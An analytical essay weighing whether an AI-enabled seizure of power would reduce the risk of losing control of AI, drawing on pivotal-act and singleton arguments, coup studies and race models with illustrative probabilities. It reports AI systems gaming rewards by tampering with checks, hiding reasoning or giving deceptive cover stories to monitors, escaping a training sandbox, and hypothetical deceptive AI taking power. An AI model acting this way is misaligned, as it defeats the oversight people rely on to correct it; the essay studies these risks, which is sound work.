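# Whether Seizing Control to End the AI Race Would Lower the Risk of Losing Control of AI

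## The AI race, loss of control, and what a seizure of power would be

A few companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms human experts at nearly every kind of work, and the United States government treats the competition as a contest with China. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems, and that competition makes this more likely because a developer who stops to make a system safe may fall behind one who does not.

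Some people conclude from this that a seizure of power would lower the risk of losing control of AI, compared with letting the race go on. If one person or group used AI to seize power, they argue, that group would have no competitors left, so it could slow AI development down and make AI safe before going further. This idea is related to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action that greatly improves humanity's chances, typically by using AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what "losing control", "seizure" and "the race" mean.

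### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives a reward whenever it passes a test. Suppose developers want a system that writes working programs, and they reward it each time a program passes a set of automatic checks. The system may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the checks, which earns the same reward for less work. Its goal would then be to make the checks pass, while its developers wanted programs that work. Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment.

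Here the damage is small and the remedy is obvious. Someone notices the tampering, repairs the checks and trains the system again. In a loss of control, or AI takeover, AI systems pursue goals of their own and humans can no longer correct or stop them. For the tampering to lead to a takeover, the system has to become capable enough to evade correction before its developers notice the problem.

Neither condition looks far-fetched in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. She reported that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that they will bypass safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score. Developers used to catch a lot of this by reading the reasoning that models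 wrote out. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or supply a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These accounts of internal tests are anonymous, and a model that conceals how it earned a reward is not necessarily plotting to take control. But the concealment makes a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting such a plot.

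Fixing such problems takes time. Developers have to test the system, work out why it behaved as it did, change the training, test again, and make sure the new training removed the bad behaviour and didn't just teach the system to hide it better. How much time they can spend on this without being overtaken depends on how far ahead they are of the next developer. A company that is six months ahead can spend most of that time on safety and still be first, but one that is two weeks ahead may be overtaken before it finishes the work. An AI race here means competition between companies or states in which each fears being overtaken and so has reason to save time on safety.

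OpenAI faced this trade-off in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a developer in a race can stop, at least for a while, even when it believes that stopping hurts its competitive position.

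### What counts as a seizure

The idea of an AI-enabled seizure of power owes much to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by a research nonprofit in April of that year. They consider cases in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to take control of a state. The likeliest culprits, in their judgement, are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are not exempt. They identify three risk factors:

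- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone, and so escape the dependence on other people that constrains even dictators.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which seem to serve the law and the public while they advance the interests of a small group.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence.

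Nobody has staged a coup of this sort, so the account rests mostly on reasoning about what advanced AI would permit. Some of it has a basis in experiment, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. All three risk factors require AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published, and the two about loyalty also require governments and armies to use AI in important positions. The seizure argument therefore applies to a future that may be close, rather than to the chatbots on sale now.

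People who discuss seizures of power often conflate quite different amounts of it. In the smallest case, the leader of an AI company takes over the country where it operates. The leader then controls domestic rivals, but laboratories abroad continue as before.

On a larger scale, one country could come to dominate all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says such a state could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". An elected government might do this without a coup, with its courts, opposition and voters still in place at home. Everyone outside that country may consider its domination illegitimate, but it is a seizure of power in the sense used here only if a person or small group holds the power.

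At the largest scale, one group rules the world. Forethought describes how a seizure of power at a smaller scale could lead to this. Very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance, and whoever had staged a successful coup there would then effectively control the rest of the world. That country would be the one at the frontier of AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future.

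The argument for seizure requires a seizure at or near the largest scale, because it assumes a sole controller, meaning a person or group that is in charge of advanced AI after a successful seizure and has no competitor able to catch up soon. If a coup in one country left a foreign laboratory two months behind, the new dictator would still be in a race.

Several other events can reduce competition without being seizures of power. A legislature that regulates AI acts with lawful authority, and courts or a later legislature can undo what it did. When laboratories merge, they stop competing with each other, but the combined company is still subject to the state. Governments that sign a treaty consent to its limits and can usually withdraw. A company may also get far ahead in the market because its products are better, which gives it money, influence and perhaps a long lead, but no right to govern.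 Legitimacy distinguishes these events from a seizure such as an AI-enabled coup, which Forethought calls "wholly illegitimate".

Some cases are hard to classify as seizures of power. A single project with much stronger AI than its competitors raises the risk of a coup even if it won its position fairly, and an ambitious head of state may dismantle constitutional checks through steps that each look legal. A practical test in these cases is whether courts, voters or other states can still refuse what the project or leader demands.

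### The race in late 2026

Whether a seizure lowers risk depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without it. People usually take this to be continued competition. That competition has changed quickly, even within the past few months.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are very close at the front of the race, and Google is also in contention. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering, so which model led depended on the tests chosen. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now top the index. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, which Mills's sources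 describe as far more powerful than anything on sale. No outsider knows how long any company's lead is, and the companies may not know either.

AI companies are already racing, but it is less clear whether states are. In 2024 a commission of the United States Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as humans in all areas, and in September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both as evidence that the idea of a race with China has taken hold in America. They see three dangers in acting on it: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI as each side cuts corners on safety. But they judge that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the superpowers still have some choice about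 whether to race.

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled humans on many tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's time horizon. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

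Of those figures, the doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

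METR's tasks also leave out some kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies, Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the two companies observed. This gap is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "can replace an employee for three days", but a weaker reason to expect the growth to stop.

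One cause of the speed is that AI now does some of the research that produces better AI. METR's evaluators spent months inside Anthropic studying this. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take part of this on trust. The fear is that each improvement will speed up the next until AI improves AI with hardly any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a pessimist on these matters, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a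 naive extrapolation puts this less than a year away.

Mills reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Her sources said those models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

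Six days later, both chief executives called for AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had already urged a slowdown in September, said the company was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei said this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

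If rivals keep to METR's trend of a doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks their systems can handle become roughly 30% longer during a six-week pause and about 9% longer during a 14-day pause. A 30% gain matters to a company with a narrow lead, but a two-week pause is close to nothing to someone who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who holds the latter view, compared the offer to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

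OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a wider proposal on the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This bears directly on the case for seizure because, on their account, the same competition that shortens the time for safety work also helps keep any one group from taking over.

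The baseline for judging a seizure of power is therefore a fast, close race in which the leading competitors have begun to slow down a little and to ask for rules that would make everyone slow down. The comparison should take this restraint into account without assuming that it will last.

### The question

Does a seizure lower the probability of losing control of AI, relative to that baseline? In symbols, the argument succeeds if

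P(loss of control | seizure) < P(loss of control | baseline).

The left side has to cover the whole course of events, including the danger while the group is taking power, when it may rely heavily on AI systems that nobody has had time to check. Forethought raises the possibility that a coup succeeds at first, but the deceptively misaligned AI that carried it out later seizes power for itself. The left side also includes the residual risk, the risk of losing control that remains after a seizure has succeeded, because a sole controller who never makes AI safe has only delayed the danger.

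A seizure of power could lower the risk of losing control of AI and still be bad overall. A ruler might keep every AI system perfectly obedient and use them to commit atrocities and stay in power indefinitely. By the measure above, that reign would be a complete success, because one human would always have control of AI.

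## The argument that one controller would be safer than a race

The case for a seizure is that a careful company can delay only its own next model, so a less careful rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Someone who could stop every developer could halt at the first sign of trouble, wait as long as the research took, and resume only with good evidence that the next system was safe. That person wouldn't need to be kind, because even a tyrant has reason to fear an AI that obeys nobody.

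This is the strongest form of the argument, which predates the current race. Most of the people who developed its parts were not arguing for a coup, and at least one wrote largely out of fear of dictatorship.

### Bostrom's singleton and Dewey's period of risk

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton. Bostrom also allows for one with no government in the usual sense, in which everybody follows the same self-enforcing moral code.

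All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each has a reason not to. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among such problems. He also thought that a breakthrough in AI might produce a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up. These two claims make up most of the argument for a sole controller.

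But Bostrom also wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state adopts a ruinous policy today, other states may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and its reformers can imitate better-run countries. A world under one bad government would have none of these protections. Bostrom added that creating a singleton by force could be harmful and risky where opponents have significant power, although he thought that trying to prevent one could also do harm.

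His concept is also broader than the one the seizure argument needs. His list of possible singletons includes a friendly superintelligent machine, and a hostile one would fit the definition equally well. An AI takeover would therefore also end the race. Having a single decision-maker protects against loss of control only if that decision-maker is human and stays in charge of the machines, which the seizure argument has to establish separately.

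Daniel Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, explained why the race has to end at some point. A fast takeoff is a sudden jump from fairly modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. If every AI project carries some risk that such a jump will be catastrophic, Dewey reasoned, humanity's chances of survival decay exponentially until something ends the period of risk. In the simplest case each project carries the same independent risk p, and the chance of surviving n projects is

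(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of survival is 95% after one project, about 60% after ten and about 8% after fifty. A developer's own caution does little to reduce this overall risk because, as Dewey notes, many other projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution.

This is a good reason to want the period of risk to end, but a weaker reason to want a seizure. Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end it, including international coordination. The others are a "sovereign" AI, which acts on its own judgement to keep the world safe; a project whose human members use powerful AI for the same purpose; and some other decisive technological advantage. A seizure most resembles the project that uses powerful AI. The arithmetic also applies to a sole controller, since each new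 system it trains is another chance for something to go wrong. A monopoly lowers the risk only if the monopolist builds fewer dangerous systems or makes each one safer.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) includes a class of solutions headed "First AI Seizes World Power". One option is to gain a decisive advantage with AI that does not improve itself, and then to create an "AI Nanny", a system that watches over the world and prevents dangerous developments. The next heading covers a single global AI that people build by collective effort, so one AI project could become dominant without a seizure of power.

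### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" has a stricter meaning than people often give it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* page defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer would not qualify, because people would still face the same danger from AI afterwards. On most readings, delaying rival developers for ten years would not qualify either if everyone then ended up back where they had started.

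The Arbital page dates from 2015, but according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly only after 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, released a series of conversations about AI risk. Most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as successes, but researchers narrowed it to successes because they had no concise word for them.

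In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky explained why he thinks such an act is necessary. He argues that the leading developer cannot solve the problem by declining to build dangerous AI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guesses that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the powerful developers refrained, he argues, weaker ones would eventually build dangerous AI unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

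He also rejects building a weak AI and treating the problem as solved. Such a system might be as safe as a sponge, he points out, but building it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that whoever first has sufficiently powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else while only one or a few developers have it.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs" (the graphics processing units on which developers train AI), though he says he doesn't advocate it. Every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he picked one he could disown when people objected. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of how much power an actual pivotal act would take. He uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they would work on a system capable of doing something that large. He says many clever proposals fail this test, either because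 the system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would be hard to align.

The argument for seizing control faces a serious difficulty. Yudkowsky holds that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that any AI strong enough to stop all other developers is also strong enough to be lethal if its goals are wrong. Its makers would have to align it before they used it, in whatever time the race allows. They would gain years for safety work only after relying on it. The plan could still succeed if making an AI safe for one limited task is much easier than making it safe in general. Most discussion of pivotal acts rests on that hope, but Yudkowsky is not optimistic about it.

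A pivotal act is also different from a seizure of control. Someone could stop all dangerous AI projects and leave every government otherwise in place, and a dictator could conquer the world without doing anything about AI safety. The two overlap because a group that can stop every state and company from building AI has decisive power over them in at least that respect, which nobody authorised it to use. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of direction but objects to having one actor bring about all of it.

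### If alignment works but everyone has it

One alignment researcher, who thought the technical problem could probably be solved, argued that disaster could still follow if many people had AI systems that did what they were asked, even if no machine took over. On this view, solving alignment might not remove the need for a single controller.

On this argument, the people in charge of the first powerful systems will probably make them follow orders, partly because that is easier than giving an AI good values and partly because people in charge tend to like power. They probably won't stop others from building the same thing, because the first system may not be strong enough if AI improves gradually, the attempt could escalate to nuclear war, and they may lose their nerve. More and more people then come to command AI that can improve itself. Their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a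 game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked than if everybody did. They play it only once, because the first attacker probably wins outright. Sooner or later, somebody tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

A critic of this argument pointed out an apparent contradiction. If the first attack wins, the first owner could have stopped its rivals without much trouble, but an attack doesn't settle anything if stopping rivals is hard. A partial answer is that an attack might be feasible but very bloody, so decent owners would put it off and a ruthless one would not. The world may therefore get a sole controller in any case, and waiting may make a bad one more likely.

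This seems a fairly strong reason to fear many powerful owners, though it depends on attack being much easier than defence. It is a weaker reason to think that a seizure lowers the risk of losing control of AI. If people with obedient AI systems fought a war and the worst of them won, it would be a catastrophe, but a human would have remained in charge throughout. The argument bears on loss of control indirectly, because an owner whose AI is improving itself in secret and in haste is unlikely to check it carefully. The researcher hoped that the first people with such systems would see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium rather than seek conquest. They would enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

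According to the post announcing Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. In the online discussion of the study in 2025, a reader replied that this logic fails because a human takeover would pre-empt an AI takeover by ending the race, which creates most of the danger. If so, the reader argued, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, and preventing coups might do harm.

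The reader is right that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be much worse than a coup has to ask how preventing coups affects the probability of an AI takeover. The post's author replied that the two aims rarely conflict, since monitoring AI systems, auditing them for hidden loyalties and securing them against tampering all help prevent both. But the reader also assumes, without argument, that competition causes most of the risk and that a coup would end it, and does not address the danger of the coup itself.

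### Aschenbrenner's version for states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made a related argument about countries in his book-length *Situational Awareness*, published on June 4, 2024. He predicted that AI as capable as humans at knowledge work could arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national security site Lawfare, thought the assumptions behind this prediction needed more scrutiny.

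Aschenbrenner's chapter *The free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would compress decades of military research into a short time. In an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement, even a lead of a few months might be enough.

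Aschenbrenner argues that a larger lead would leave more room for safety. He expects developers to need to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-month lead could do neither without risking its position, while one with a "healthy lead" of about two years could give up part of it for safety. In his account, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He considers a treaty before that point fanciful, because a country that secretly broke it could gain an unbeatable advantage within months.

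Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to lead, rather than one person to seize control. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence might never fall, and says he puts his faith in competition and the correction of errors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar but harsher view, the "dominance doctrine", which includes no offer of a deal. Under this doctrine, the first country to reach superintelligence would stop all other AI programmes by threats or military action and make its own dominance permanent.

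In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues objected that it is unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was supposed to work. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumed that an American government with such a lead would want to use it for safety work. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. An American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

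Someone who favours a seizure can dismiss the last point, at least if the only question is whether AI escapes human control, because that person is proposing a dictator at home. The other objections apply equally to a seizure. Foreign governments have at least as much reason to attack a usurper as to attack an elected president, and a usurper may care no more about alignment than an elected government does.

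Aschenbrenner's plan also requires somebody to race for the lead first. Two of the same authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They granted many of the assumptions of people who favour racing, but still concluded that a race would increase many kinds of risk and that the winner's chance of a decisive advantage may be lower than it seems. They wrote that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and each side can influence the other.

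If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a two-year lead would let the leader's systems handle tasks about a hundred times as long as its rivals' systems could, compared with about one and a half times as long for a two-month lead. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and remain eighteen months ahead without seizing control, so a seizure would add only protection against losing the lead later. A developer with a two-month lead would depend on the seizure for nearly all its protection from rivals, and would have had the least time to check the AI it relied on to carry it out.

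### The five premises

The case for a seizure combines these ideas into five premises:

1. Competition causes much of the risk of losing control of AI.
2. A seizure ends that competition, everywhere that matters and for long enough to matter.
3. The sole controller slows AI development down.
4. The sole controller uses the extra time well, so that later AI systems are safer.
5. The seizure adds less risk than it removes.

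Bostrom and Yudkowsky give reasons for the second premise, and Aschenbrenner's discussion of cashing in a lead illustrates the third and fourth. Those two are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. A ruler might halt all AI development for twenty years, learn nothing and then restart with the same problems, or might fund excellent safety research while building new systems as fast as ever.

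The argument depends on all of its first four premises holding. If competition causes only a small part of the danger, perhaps because alignment is very hard for anybody, a ruler with no competitors still faces most of the danger. If a foreign laboratory survives, the ruler is still racing. Someone who thinks each of the four is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41%, so the plan is more likely than not to disappoint even though each step seems sensible. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because the premises are matters of degree and a ruler who slows down a little may still reduce the risk a little.

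The fifth premise is about the attempt to seize control. Bostrom touched on it when he warned about creating a singleton by force. Yudkowsky insists that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous, which is another reason to worry about the attempt.

### A test with numbers

An attempted seizure can end in three ways as far as the risk is concerned. AI may end up in control during the attempt. The attempt may succeed, leaving a human sole controller and some residual risk. Or it may fail, leaving the world without a sole controller and perhaps in worse shape than before. Let

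- b be the baseline risk of losing control, with no attempt;
- a be the chance that AI ends up in control during the attempt;
- s be the chance that the attempt succeeds;
- r be the residual risk after success;
- f be the risk after a failed attempt.

The chance of failure without an AI takeover is then 1 − a − s, and an attempt lowers the risk only if

a + s·r + (1 − a − s)·f < b.

All the risks have to cover the same period, so r includes the risk that the ruler's own AI systems take over ten years later.

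Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of losing control of AI is 30% if the race continues, 10% if a seizure succeeds and 40% if it fails. Suppose also that an attempt has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of an AI takeover while it is under way, which leaves a 40% chance of failure. The attempt then carries a total risk of 31% (10% from the attempt itself, 5% from success and 16% from failure), slightly worse than leaving the race alone. Comparing only the 10% risk after success with the 30% risk of the race would suggest that a seizure cuts the risk by two thirds, but that ignores the chance that the attempt fails or leads to a takeover. With the other four numbers fixed, the attempt lowers the total risk only if the chance of a takeover during it is below about 8.3%.

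Small changes in the assumptions move the answer to either side of the baseline, which is 30% in every row here:

| Illustrative case | a | s | r | f | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| More reliable AI and a likelier success | 5% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Ruler makes AI perfectly safe afterwards | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 26% |
| Ruler does little safety work | 10% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 38.5% |
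| Failure leaves the race no worse than before | 10% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 27% |

Even if the ruler made AI perfectly safe, the total risk would be only four percentage points below the baseline, because most of the remaining risk comes from the attempt and the possibility that it fails.

Rearranging the inequality gives the fifth premise in exact form:

a·(1 − b) + (1 − a − s)·(f − b) < s·(b − r).

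The left side is the risk that the attempt adds, both by turning a possible AI takeover into an actual one and by making the race more dangerous if the attempt fails. The right side is the risk that success removes, multiplied by the chance of success. In the starting example, the left side is 11 percentage points and the right side is 10.

A pessimist about the race may find this test easy to pass. If the baseline is 80%, the risk after failure is 85%, and the other three numbers stay as they were in the starting example, an attempt lowers the total to 49%. But the five numbers depend on one another. Someone who sets the baseline at 80% because AI is hard to align should also expect the AI that carries out the seizure and the ruler's later systems to be hard to align. If that pessimist raises a and r to 50% and lowers s to 20%, the total is 85.5%, which is higher than the 80% risk from the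 race.

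## How much of the danger comes from competition

The first premise concerns how much more likely a developer in a race is to lose control of its AI than a developer with no rivals. If the chance is 70% in a race and 60% without rivals, ending the race lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Nobody has measured this difference, so the evidence consists of mathematical models, an experiment with a simplified race, and the judgement of people who have long thought about the problem.

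### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

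Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both start at total safety. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point, from 50% to 51%. It also accepts an extra one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of half a point. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to cut safety. But winning becomes worth less as safety falls, because it more often ends in disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another one-point cut has fallen to half a point, equal to the loss, so both teams stop there, and the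 risk of disaster is 50%.

For n teams in this position, the level of safety at which nobody gains by changing course is

s = μ/(en),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). Extra teams and extra enmity both raise it. A larger μ lowers it, because skimping gains a team little when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it cuts safety just enough to make overtaking not worth the runner-up's while. With a lead of Δ in capability, that leaves it with safety of Δ/e. A lopsided race is then fairly safe, and a close one, like the present contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, is about as dangerous as the model allows. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

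| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, halving the enmity between them eliminates the risk. Reducing the number of teams would do so only if a single team remained. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, and the one exception is a case where each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

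### Why the lone team is safe

The paper doesn't work out the case of a single team, but its set-up implies the answer. A lone team wins whatever it does. Cutting safety by a point gains it nothing and adds a full point of risk, so it chooses total safety and the risk of disaster is zero. (Putting n = 1 into the formula can give a different answer, but the formula assumes there is another team to overtake.) Going from two teams to one therefore cuts the risk from 50% to zero, which makes the first premise look very strong.

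The trouble is that this zero is an assumption and not a finding. Teams in the model can have perfect safety whenever they want it, and its only price is speed relative to their rivals, so competition causes all of the danger by construction. For a lone developer to be safe in reality, at least four things have to hold:

- Total safety is achievable, and the developer knows how to achieve it.
- It judges correctly how safe its system is.
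- It has no reason to hurry apart from its rivals.
- No new competitor appears while it takes its precautions.

The model also assumes that a disaster would hurt the developer along with everyone else. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that builds on the model, notes that a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of zero. That seems about right for a loss of control, since the people who caused it would almost certainly suffer too.

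The example so far assumes that a team taking every known precaution faces no risk. Suppose instead that such a team still fails 40% of the time. The two rivals still cut their safety to one half, because the extra danger shrinks the gains and the losses from cutting it in the same proportion. Their risk is now 70%, compared with 40% for a lone team, so competition adds 30 percentage points instead of 50. Whoever ended the race would still face the 40% risk.

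A race can also be dangerous without tempting anyone to cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which some developers ignore safety. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such developer, who then wins. If each developer has a 10% chance of being reckless, a group of five has about a 41% chance of including a reckless one. Reducing the group to one developer lowers the chance to 10%, but only if the survivor is chosen at random, and people willing to seize power are not a random sample of AI developers.

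### Races that take time

Armstrong's race is over in a single move. Actual AI development takes months or years, and safety researchers learn things along the way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model around that fact. It covers the period from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. At any moment the danger is

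λ = (h + k·v)·e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having systems of the current capability in use, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the danger that each increase in capability brings, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Going slower means that people know more about safety when each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends longer exposed to each dangerous system. Delay helps only if the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it. If safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would raise the risk, and in Gan's calibration even companies acting together would not slow down.

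Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Under a common rule that binds every company, they accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. When three companies race, each requires a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and fears losing the commercial prize.

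| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

With a single company, Gan's condition for accepting delay becomes the same as the condition for the common rule. A monopolist as patient as these companies would therefore also take 69 months and run a 6% risk. This is the best quantitative support for the first premise. But the monopolist reaches that result by putting 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, which amounts to nearly stopping that research for almost six years. When the common rule may add no more than a year, the risk falls only to 47%, not far below the risk with two companies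 racing. In this model, the years of waiting make AI safer, and having no rivals helps only because it makes the company willing to wait.

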